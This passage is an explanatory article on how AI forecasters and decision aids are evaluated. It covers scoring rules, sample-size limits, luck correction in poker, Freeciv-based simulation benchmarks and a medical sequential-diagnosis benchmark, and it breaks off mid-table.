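These two forecasters also differ by a lot, and a smaller difference takes more questions to detect. If one forecaster gives the exact probability *p* of each event and leads the other by an average score of *d*, the lead reaches two standard errors after 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d* questions. For events with an even chance and a lead of 0.01, that is 400 questions. Leads of this size are realistic, since *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, puts the possible advantage over a busy prediction market at roughly 0.01 to 0.03. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast the same 104 football matches, and none of the 21 pairwise comparisons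 was statistically significant.

Adding participants does not solve this problem. Suppose a thousand people copy the 10% forecaster on six questions like the flood one, and another thousand copy the 30% forecaster. The second group scores better if at least two of the six events happen, which is 11% of the time, the same as with one person in each group. Extra participants average out differences between people, such as carelessness or odd guesses, but everyone is scored on the same six results.

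The same limit applies to the 991 participants. Schoenegger and colleagues estimated that the good assistant reduced error by 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.28. That interval describes how the result might change if other people answered the same questions. If we instead treat the six differences in the table as a random sample of questions, the rough interval is 0.02 to 0.40 for the good assistant and about −0.02 to 0.51 for the flawed one, which includes the possibility of no benefit. Six questions are too few for these intervals to be precise, but their width helps explain why one misunderstood question could change which assistant looked better.

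### Calibration, resolution and easy questions

A single average score hides different kinds of skill. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, a split that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to compare teams of AI agents:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it isn't. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, so no forecaster can reduce it.

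Suppose floods happen on 10% of occasions. Someone who always says 10% has perfect calibration and no resolution, and scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which comes entirely from the uncertainty term. A better forecaster says 40% on the riskiest fifth of occasions and 2.5% on the rest. If those figures are right, resolution is 0.0225 and the score falls to 0.0675. If this forecaster instead says 60% on the risky occasions, calibration error adds 0.008 and the score rises to 0.0755, which is still better than the 0.09 of the perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 10%.

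*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* makes a similar point with a papal election. A forecast that gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. One that gives five favourites 10% each is more informative, but it scores worse on calibration even if one of them wins.

Uncertainty matters because any forecaster can score well on a set of easy questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a constant forecast equal to the base rate, and compares models with one another only on questions that both answered. An average over mixed questions can also mislead. In an example from *Pitfalls* with 50 rare events and 50 coin-flip events, a forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips scores about 0.125. That is worse than the score of about 0.10 for a forecaster who has no special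 knowledge of the rare events but is moderately good at the coin flips. The first forecaster is still more useful to someone who has to prepare for rare disasters.

### From a score to a decision

The Brier score is directly linked to the cost-loss rule for evacuations. Suppose many officials would each lose 1 if an event caught them unprepared. Each can prevent the loss by paying *t*, so they act when the forecast *q* is above *t*. Compared with someone who knew the future, an official who fails to act before an event loses an extra 1 − *t*, and one who acts needlessly loses an extra *t*.

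Now let the officials' thresholds range evenly from 0 to 1. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above *q* has failed to act, and their average extra loss is

∫ from *q* to 1 of (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *q*)²/2

If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below *q* has acted unnecessarily, and the average extra loss is *q*²/2. In both cases, the average extra loss is half the Brier score. A lower average Brier score therefore means higher average payoffs for a population of users with evenly spread thresholds.

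Real users have particular thresholds. The first town should evacuate only above 20%. If the true risk is 18%, a forecast of 0% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.0324, but the official correctly decides not to evacuate. A forecast of 21% has a penalty of only 0.0009, but it leads to an evacuation that costs 20, when staying would have cost 18 on average. Raising the forecast from 0% to 15% would greatly improve the score but would not change this town's decision. It could matter a great deal to a hospital with a cheap precaution worth taking at 5%.

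Other proper scores give more weight to some thresholds than to others. The logarithmic score puts heavy weight on those near 0 and 1. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of score matters for training. They trained five copies of one open-weight model on about 7,000 questions drawn from news events, using a different proper score for each copy, and tested them on 965 more questions.

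The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648, but the copy trained on the logarithmic score was close behind at 0.1653. Their calibration differed more: the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 5.7 percentage points for the Brier-trained copy and 4.3 for the log-trained copy. The copy trained on a score concentrated on thresholds near 50% did worst, with a Brier score of 0.1731 and a calibration gap of 9.5 points, not much better than the untrained model's 11. For comparison, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, and always forecasting the base rate of 28.5% would have scored about 0.204. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run for each copy, so the small differences may not recur if the training is repeated.

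### When the choice of score reverses the ranking

Many decisions depend on a quantity, such as how many hospital beds an epidemic will fill. A forecaster can give a range of possible values with probabilities. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the sum of the forecast's Brier scores at every possible cut-off ("more than 100 beds", "more than 101" and so on). If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error that Schoenegger and colleagues used.

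Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that the CRPS can rank models very differently from a score on a yes-or-no question. They gave language models the early weeks of 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, without saying what the numbers represented. Models with better general benchmark results tended to make better forecasts two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64) but worse ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). Brier scores at a single cut-off did not show this reversal. In forecasts about a simulated strategy game, the correlation was +0.45 on Brier scores and −0.42 on the CRPS.

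The stronger models extrapolated the rapid growth, so their high-end estimates were far too high when the epidemic peaked. A yes-or-no question caps the penalty for this error. If the question is whether cases will exceed one thousand and they don't, forecasts of ten thousand and ten million are equally wrong. The stronger models kept their advantage on artificial data that grew in a straight line before crashing, which suggests that fast growth is essential to the problem.

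Hiding what the numbers meant accounts for some of the effect. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and starting date for a set of COVID-19 series, the stronger models again forecast better than the weaker ones. Naming the context didn't help with hyperinflation. One model's answer on Brazilian prices included a note that a currency reform might stop the rise, but its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

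An official who only needs to know whether cases will exceed the hospital's capacity can use the yes-or-no ranking, but one who buys beds in proportion to the forecast needs the continuous ranking.

### People forecasting with newer models

More recent studies compare people using AI with the AI on its own, which Schoenegger and colleagues did not do. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams in Berkeley, California, forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each member gave an individual forecast. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, and four models working alone averaged 0.055.

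Of the 42 people with AI, Ming classed 24 as having mostly adopted the model's answer, and they scored 0.104. Nine used the model to check a guess they had already made, and they scored 0.317, worse than saying 50% every time. The other nine went back and forth with the model, explored what might change its answer, and scored 0.038, close to the market's 0.035.

These results are weak evidence that everyone should learn to work like the last group. Ming sorted people into these styles afterwards, and the best group was already more curious and more intellectually humble. The groups were tiny, and the study used only 30 questions. Averaged over all three styles, people with AI scored about 0.136, hardly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone.

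Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, also found no benefit from adding people to the best model. They had models, 346 managers and three trained investors predict which live projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would do best. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, while the human evaluators reached at most 0.45, and no human–AI team beat that model. A ranking doesn't measure calibration, though, so this result can't show whether anyone's probabilities were accurate enough to base an investment on.

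### Leaked answers and copied forecasts

Testing AI forecasters on past events gives quick results but makes it hard to keep answers from leaking. Sometimes the fact that a question has already resolved reveals its answer. *Pitfalls* gives the example of asking a model in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would not have reached that age until 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. In one published set, at least 3.8% of questions had resolved early in this way.

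Search tools also leak later information, even with a date limit. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date only gained that association with the Capitol riot of 2021. Evaluators can't rely on a model's official knowledge cut-off either. One version of GPT-4o denied having information about events after October 2023, but gave the date of a November 2023 summit when told that its cut-off was a month later. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the summit in advance.

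Questions about the future avoid these leaks, but evaluators have to wait for the answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) showed that such questions can be produced in large numbers, using a system that wrote 1,499 of them and later resolved about 95% correctly. The remaining errors matter because they can make a completely honest forecast score worse than a dishonest one. If 5% of answers are wrong at random, a forecaster who is certain that an event won't happen gets the best expected Brier score by saying 5% instead of 0%.

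A model can also do well on future questions by copying other people's forecasts. This is sensible for a user's assistant, but it makes the score a poor measure of the model's own judgement. *Pitfalls* recommends showing models the market price and measuring how much their forecasts improve on it.

### AI against expert forecasters

Copying is central to the dispute over whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about the future, has compared the two since 2024. In its first round, superforecasters clearly beat the best model (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *ForecastBench*). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system also ranked above the superforecasters'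 median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

The institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledges that superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, unlike in their normal work. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

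It also raises the problem of copying, since one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a test in which ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI bots made forecasts over the same season, which avoids the old human baseline. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

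*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions with the market prices the benchmark had supplied. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that no forecaster had beaten the price, including the superforecasters' median. Matching that median on these questions therefore does not necessarily require any skill beyond reading the market price.

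The Metaculus comparison is better evidence of current ability because the professionals and the bots were forecasting at the same time. Failing to find a difference between the two groups doesn't prove they are equal, though, and four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot.

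## Poker matches and replayed simulations: removing luck from results

Poker researchers have the same problem as people who compare forecasters, because the better player can lose for a long time. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against the poker program Claudico over seven days and won by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. More hands would have settled the matter but taken more of the professionals' time. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), short for "action-informed value assessment tool", describes a way to learn more from each hand instead.

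### Subtracting the luck of the draw

A poker hand mixes choices, such as whether to bet, with chance events, such as which card comes next. For each chance event, the evaluator estimates the value of the player's position before and after it. The player can't influence the card, so the evaluator treats the change in value as luck and subtracts it from the final result.

Suppose the betting is over, the pot is 100, and the player has an 80% chance of winning it when the last card is dealt. The position is worth 80 before that card, so the evaluator credits the player with 80 whether the player wins or loses. If the player wins, the card has added 20, which the evaluator subtracts from the result (100 − 20 = 80). If the player loses, the card has taken away 80, which the evaluator adds back (0 + 80 = 80).

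The official kept people at home when the flood risk was 10%. If the town floods, the same correction adds the 90 lost to bad luck back to the result.

AIVAT also corrects for the player's own randomness. Good poker players bluff unpredictably, and a program that bluffs one time in ten may happen to do it at a bad moment. If the evaluator knows the program's probabilities, it can correct for these random choices as it does for the luck of the deal. Opponents don't see the program's cards, so they would have played the same way whatever it held. The evaluator can therefore average over all the cards the program might have held, weighted by how likely each was given the way it played.

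### Poor estimates add noise but not bias

Nobody can value most poker positions exactly. The method still works because the evaluator calculates the value before a card is dealt by averaging its estimates for each possible card, weighted by the card's probability, rather than estimating that value separately. The table shows the results for the pot of 100 with good and bad estimates.

| Estimated value after a win / a loss | Value before the card | Corrected result if the player wins | Corrected result if the player loses | Average | Standard deviation |
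|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 100 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 100 / 0 (perfect) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 / 10 (rough) | 50 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 0 / 100 (backwards) | 20 | 120 | −80 | 80 | 80 |

The average is always 80. To see why, let *p*(*a*) be the probability of card *a* and *u*(*a*) the estimated value after it. The value before the card is *ū* = Σ *p*(*a*)*u*(*a*), and the correction is *ū* − *u*(*a*). Its average over all cards is

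Σ *p*(*a*)[*ū* − *u*(*a*)] = *ū* − *ū* = 0

whatever the estimates are. Good estimates reduce the noise and terrible ones increase it, but neither changes the average. This also means that players can't raise their average score by changing their play to suit the method.

The proof assumes that the estimates don't depend on the results under evaluation. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, tested what happens when this assumption is violated. They fitted the estimates to the same 10,000 hands they were evaluating, which the program Pluribus had played against professionals. With one set of estimates, all 14 players appeared to have won more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and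 even a tenth of one per hand is a very high win rate.) With other sets, Kim and Sandholm could make any given player appear to have won, or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance. Evaluators should therefore fix their estimates before they see the data.

### How many hands the correction saves

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It cut the standard deviation of a hand's result from 25.96 chips to 8.10. The number of hands needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the method needs about a tenth as many hands. The estimates it used came from a crude model of the game that didn't distinguish between most card situations. Correcting for the cards but not for the program's own choices would have reduced the number of hands by only about a third.

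In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) used AIVAT to evaluate their poker program of the same name against 33 professionals. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand before AIVAT's correction for luck and 0.486 after it, so it had been slightly lucky. The raw result was already more than four standard deviations from zero, and the corrected one was more than twenty, so the correction was more useful for judging individual matches. Of the eleven professionals who finished the requested 3,000 hands, DeepStack beat ten by a statistically significant margin.

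The correction turned Pluribus's loss of 0.070 big blinds per hand (standard error 0.088) into a win of 0.048 (standard error 0.025). Kim and Sandholm didn't have Pluribus's strategy and could correct only for the cards. An earlier method of this kind gave a standard error of 0.085, hardly better than no correction. This is a problem for using the method on human decisions, because people usually can't say how likely they were to have chosen differently.

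Language models are easier to test. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) analysed 71,439 hands by 15 poker agents based on language models. For the typical agent, uncorrected results needed 74 times as many hands to reach the same precision as luck-corrected results. Extra hands add to the cost of testing, which *PokerSkill* (2026) puts at $10,500 to $45,000 per agent for 150,000 hands.

Evaluators also have to decide when to stop testing. In a simulation by Li, Chen and Huang, an evaluator kept checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopped as soon as it favoured one agent. When the agents were equally good, this produced a false winner 61% of the time. The researchers recommend intervals designed to stay valid when checked constantly.

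### Why the odds have to be right

An evaluator who uses the wrong probabilities for chance events gets a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the evaluator thinks the player with an 80% chance of winning has only a 70% chance. If the evaluator correctly values a win at 100 and a loss at 0, the corrected result is 70 every time. The raw results would average 80 in the long run, but the corrected results have no spread to suggest an error.

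Poker odds can be calculated from the deck, but an official has only a forecast of the flood risk. If the forecast is 10% and the true risk is 30%, the corrected payoff for staying is always −10, although the real expected payoff is −30. The correction would remove the effect of the floods that could have shown the forecast was too low. An evaluator therefore can't test an AI forecasting tool by using the tool's own probabilities to remove luck.

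AIVAT measures a player's average performance, not the quality of individual decisions. With perfect estimates and complete knowledge of both players' strategies, every hand would get the same corrected score, including hands in which the player happened to make a mistake. To grade one decision, an evaluator has to compare the expected payoff of the chosen action with that of the alternatives.

### Restarting the world

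In a simulation, unlike in the real world, an evaluator can estimate the odds of an event by returning to a saved moment, rerunning the simulation many times and counting how often the event happens. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) built a forecasting test on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology, trade and fight.

Forecasters receive a report on the world at turn 60, with about 300 lines of text and six maps. The text includes tables of each civilization's money, cities, technologies and army, their history so far, and a list of events. Forecasters answer questions about the next 30 to 210 turns, such as how many cities a civilization will have at turn 240. The test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, from 11 worlds.

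Nine models from 2025 had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313 on the yes-or-no questions. Their combined average rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. All nine did almost perfectly on questions whose answers were in the report, so they had probably not misread it.

Lee and colleagues also used this set-up to score predictions about interventions. They copied a saved game, changed one thing and let both versions continue. In one trial they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold. Each model made forecasts with and without being told about the change, and the researchers scored both sets against what happened in the changed game. Being told about the change improved the average score of all nine models in both trials.

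One possible explanation is that models forecast differently whenever a question contains an "if". To test this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 it got with no condition, but rose to 0.360 with the real change of government. The model was therefore responding to the content of the change, but a score that bad also suggests it understood the consequences poorly or that the changed world was much harder to forecast.

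Each version of the world still had only one future, so luck could affect the scores. Lee and colleagues propose restarting each world many times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events) and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. Suppose the true chance is 10%. If forecasts are scored against a single outcome, a 30% forecast beats a 10% forecast whenever the event happens, which is one time in ten. With 100 re-runs, it wins only if the event happens more than 20 times, and the probability of that is below one in a thousand. The evaluator would still need a variety of questions, because a forecaster may be good at predicting wars and bad at predicting trade.

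Real events can be replayed only as they happened. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the first three months of 2026 for AI agents through dated news articles while they forecast 330 events. Its questions are more realistic than Freeciv's, but nobody can rerun early 2026 to find out how often those events would have happened.

### Hidden traits, edits and placebos

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Freeciv, but with 475 worlds and 1,900 points at which models make predictions. Models forecast events and quantities. They also infer hidden information by ranking civilizations on four personality traits, such as aggression, and working out three rules of the world, such as how often disasters strike. They also predict the effects of eleven kinds of edit to a saved game, such as adding gold, destroying cities or making a civilization more aggressive.

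The researchers first had to modify Freeciv, because several traits had little or no effect in the standard game and wars rarely ended.

For each edit, they simulated the future four times: once unedited, once more unedited to check that the result was the same, once with the real edit and once with a placebo. The placebo resembles the real edit but should have little effect. For example, the real edit might raise a civilization's aggression by 90 points and the placebo by 3.

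The table shows results for five of the eleven models in the main comparison when they could see the whole world. The last row shows GPT-5.6 Sol with a game manual and calculation tools.

| Model | Skill at forecasting quantities (0 = extending the trend) | Ranking hidden traits (chance = 50%) | Direction of an edit's effect (chance = 50%) | Size of an edit's effect (0 = predicting no effect) | Overall index, all settings |
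|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 50% | 57% | −0.25 | 19.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 50% | 61% | −0.35 | 21.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 54% | 65% | −0.08 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 56% | 63% | −0.60 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.26 | 52% | 60% | −0.57 | 16.9 |
| Sol with manual and tools | 0.37 | 56% | 76% | 0.13 | 51.2 |

On the overall index, 0 represents simple baselines and 100 an estimate of what a forecaster could achieve with full knowledge of the game but not of future chance events. To help set the upper limit, the researchers re-ran the game from 92 points, using eight new random seeds for each. But they scored the models' forecasts against only one future, so the proposal by Lee and colleagues remains untested on this scale. GPT-6 Astra, tested separately on 60 points, scored 36.6.

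The best forecaster of quantities, GLM-5.3, did no better than chance at ranking traits. But the evidence about traits was weak, since even a statistical model with much more detailed data got only 59% right. Sol's 56% is quite good by that standard.

Models were much worse at predicting the size of an effect. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the total error to the total size of the real effects. If an edit makes a civilization lose 10 soldiers and a model predicts a loss of 25, the error is 15 and the score is 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. A model that always predicted no effect would score 0, and all eleven models scored below 0 when given a view of the whole world.

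The placebo results help explain why. Most models changed their forecasts almost as much after a placebo as after a real edit, and for Sol the two average changes were the same to two decimal places. The models seem to have treated any change they were told about as important. A decision tool that did the same could make almost any proposed action look important.

The effects the models had to predict were partly due to luck. After an edit, the game may use its random numbers in a different order, so even a trivial edit can lead to a different war. On average, placebo futures differed from the unedited one by almost half as much as futures with new random seeds did. Li and colleagues estimate that this noise limits even an ideal forecaster to a score of about 0.39 for effect size. The noise doesn't explain scores below zero, however, because a forecaster can always score exactly zero by predicting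 no effect.

The manual and tools raised Sol's index from 27.7 to 51.2 without adding any information about the world it was forecasting. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from a lack of knowledge about how Freeciv works or a lack of tools to calculate the consequences.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

A forecast can be right because two errors cancel out. Since the simulator records every turn, Li and colleagues could check for this by asking five models to predict intermediate states about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the final answer. In one format the models filled in a table, and in another they wrote a program to simulate the game, and the researchers ran the program 50 times.

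Between 4.7% and 9.5% of predictions, depending on the model and format, beat a simple trend at the end but not along the way. An evaluator who looked only at final answers would have missed these errors. Some may not reflect bad reasoning, though, because a brief war can throw off a sensible forecast for a few turns.

Models with better intermediate predictions also tended to predict effect sizes better, with a correlation of 0.69. This is weak evidence, because there were only five models and the 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 1.00. Showing the steps did not help every model. Sol's score for effect size improved from −0.53 with free reasoning to −0.30 with the table and −0.24 with the program, though it had only 30 decision points in this test. Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker model, got worse, going from −0.41 with free reasoning to −0.46 with the table and −0.64 with the program.

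### Do better forecasters give better advice?

To test whether any of these skills help with decisions, the researchers had one agent, based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, play Freeciv with different advisers. They first ran long games, from turn 60 to turn 210, in 76 worlds. Without an adviser, the agent averaged a final score of 157.5. It scored 6.5 points more with another instance of its own model as adviser, and 3.3 more with Kimi K3. Both 95% intervals include zero by a wide margin, so the long games don't show whether the advice helped.

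A second experiment gave more control. In each of 36 worlds, the agent made a plan at one saved moment. It then made five separate revisions of that plan, one on its own and one with advice from each of four models. The researchers ran each of the six plans four times for 20 turns and compared the final scores. Starting every plan from the same position removes some of the luck, because chance events that the plans share cancel out in the comparison. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) shows that if shared events cause three quarters of the variation in results, a comparison that doesn't share them needs four times as many runs.

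The table compares each adviser's test results with the points its advice gained over the agent's own revision. The test results are percentages of the distance from the baseline to the estimated upper limit.

| Adviser | Forecasting | Hidden traits and rules | Effects of edits | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 (−2.70 to 1.33) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | 1.28 (−0.47 to 3.11) |
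| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | 1.40 (−0.26 to 3.00) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | 0.19 (−1.38 to 1.69) |

Kimi K3 was the best forecaster, but its advice had the worst average result. Opus's advice beat Kimi's by 1.94 points, with an interval from 0.55 to 3.54. This comparison is reasonable evidence that the best forecaster need not be the best adviser, but it is one of six possible comparisons between advisers, and the researchers didn't adjust for that. No adviser clearly improved on letting the agent revise its own plan.

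It is less clear which skill identifies a good adviser. Li and colleagues point to two, inferring hidden states and predicting the effects of interventions. The four models rank in the same order on inferring hidden traits and rules as they do on advice, but this would happen by chance one time in 24. Sol gave the most useful advice on average but had the lowest score for predicting the effects of edits.

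The advisers' plans seem to have been more useful than their forecasts. The researchers chose the plan that did best in two of the runs and tested it on the other two. Choosing from all six plans scored 2.36 points higher than choosing from only the agent's own two. The study had no comparison group with six unadvised plans, so some of this gain may come simply from having more plans. Choosing plans by any adviser's forecasts brought no clear gain.

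The researchers picked two games afterwards to illustrate that a model's forecasts and advice can differ in quality. In one, the agent was about to abandon two undefended cities because a calculator had put their chance of falling at 100%. Opus pointed out that this was the chance of losing a city *if* an enemy attacked it, and recommended buying a defender for a third city that was under threat. Over four runs, the revised plan ended with an average of 124 points and 3.75 cities, compared with 102 points and 1.75 cities for the original. But Opus's forecast was poor. It had expected the original plan to score about 155, and the four actual scores ranged from 83 to 111.

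In the other game, Sol estimated a 7% risk of losing any city but still recommended higher taxes and stronger defences. The agent went further than Sol had advised and finished 8 points behind the original plan. No city fell under either plan, but at a 7% risk, four runs would pass without a loss about 75% of the time, so this alone doesn't show that the precautions were a mistake. If the precautions lowered the score by 8 points, though, they were worth taking only if they guarded against a loss of more than 8/0.07, or about 114 points. The civilization had 148 points in total, so on Sol's own estimate of the risk, this was probably bad advice.

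The four runs of each plan also shared some of their luck. The agent's choices could vary from run to run, but the researchers didn't give the game a new random seed each time. Averaging the runs therefore removes less luck than averaging four independent runs would.

### From Freeciv to the real world

Models that do well in these simulated worlds also tend to do well at forecasting real events. Across 30 models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.43 between Brier scores in the simulation and on ForecastBench's questions about real data. The correlation was 0.63 for simulated questions 30 turns ahead and 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead. The simulation scores also had an overall correlation of 0.48 with a general index of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI.

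CivWorldBench's overall index had correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with four sets of real-world forecasting scores, but each comparison included only four to six models. Li and colleagues conclude that the index measures forecasting skill and not just general ability, because its correlation with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis was lower, at 0.76. However, that comparison used a different set of models. On the same models, the general index correlated more strongly with real forecasting scores than CivWorldBench did in three of the four comparisons, at 0.96 to 0.99 against 0.86 to 0.95. In the fourth, CivWorldBench had the stronger correlation, but only three models had both scores. The results may therefore mean only that more capable models are better at most things, including Freeciv.

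There is even less evidence about people. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, ten participants answered 24 questions about quantities in two simulated worlds. Their combined forecasts had an error of 0.154, about the same as the 0.152 from giving every answer equal probability. The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the game, so the pilot doesn't show how skilled forecasters would do.

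Predictions about interventions are the hardest to check. A simulator can run the future both with and without a new government, but in a real country we can observe only one of those futures. Neither study compared its intervention scores with a real-world measure of the same skill. Freeciv's civilizations also follow fixed, rule-based strategies, while real governments and companies can learn from what others do. A model that judges interventions well in the game might still misjudge how people would respond to a new tax or a flood warning.

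## AI systems that order medical tests

Doctors have to gather much of their information themselves, whereas forecasters in the Freeciv tests received a ready-made report on their world. Doctors decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Evaluators can judge these decisions by their value of information, a concept Ronald Howard formalized in 1966.

### What a flood gauge is worth

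The value of information is a rise in expected payoff. If *a* is an action and *s* is a possible result of a test, then

value = Σ *P*(*s*) × max over *a* of E[payoff | *a*, *s*] − max over *a* of E[payoff | *a*]

The first term is the average payoff from taking the best action after each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. The second is the expected payoff of the best action without the test.

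At a 10% flood risk, the official's best choice is to keep people at home, which has an expected loss of 10. With a perfect forecast, the official would evacuate only when the river was going to flood, which is one time in ten, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8 to this official, and no real forecast can be worth more.

Now suppose the official can read an upstream gauge that shows "high" before 80% of floods and on 10% of other occasions.

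| Reading | How often | Chance of a flood | Best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17% | 47% | Evacuate | 20 |
| Low | 83% | 2.4% | Stay | 2.4 |

The expected loss falls from 10 to 0.17 × 20 + 0.83 × 2.4 = 5.4, so the reading is worth 4.6.

The gauge reads low 83% of the time, and the official then does what they would have done anyway. All of the reading's value comes from the other 17% of the time, when evacuating saves an average of 27. The reading is therefore worth taking at any price below 4.6, although an inspector who looked only at a night with a low reading might call it a waste. At a price of 6, taking it would have been a mistake, even on a night when the resulting evacuation saved the town.

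A test has no value for a decision if none of its possible results would change the choice. The X-ray in Baron and Hershey's cancer case had no value because even a positive result left the woman below her threshold for treatment. The gauge would also be useless at a flood risk of 1%, since a high reading would raise the estimated risk only to about 7.5%. The value of information, including advice from an AI, therefore depends on what the decision-maker already believes.

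### Revealing a case on request

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a benchmark from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or AI system being evaluated starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

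A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and gives out only what the doctor or system requests. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. Many people and models asked for tests that the original article never mentioned. At first the Gatekeeper replied that these results were not available, but this hinted that the request was off track, so Nori and colleagues had it invent a plausible result instead. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

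Invented test results may still mislead less often than real ones, because the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and writes what a test would probably have found. If so, testing will look more valuable than it is.

Each visit to the doctor costs $300 and covers all the questions asked before the next test order. Twenty questions in a row cost the same as one, so you can't tell from the bill whether a system asks too many. A language model converts each test order into standard billing codes, which the researchers look up in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This works for over 98% of orders, and a model estimates the price of the rest.

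Another model, the Judge, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because at that level the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, mostly because the Judge had been too strict.

### How MAI-DxO chooses what to ask

Nori and colleagues also built a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five members of a medical panel. The first lists the three most likely diagnoses with probabilities and updates them after each finding. The second proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could disprove it, the fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then asks questions, orders tests or, if confident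 enough, gives a diagnosis. In one version, the panel also receives estimated prices and can cancel an order.

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected that an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, and a test supported the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

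The question was a good one to ask early, since it was nearly free and a "yes" would change the whole workup. But the researchers found the example among cases where the two systems disagreed, so it can't show how often the panel asks questions this good.

### The 2025 results

The AI results cover all 304 cases, but the physicians worked only on the 56 most recent ones, which the researchers had set aside while developing the system. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 than on the full set, so the difference in cases doesn't explain their lead over the physicians.

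| Who made the diagnosis (2025) | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
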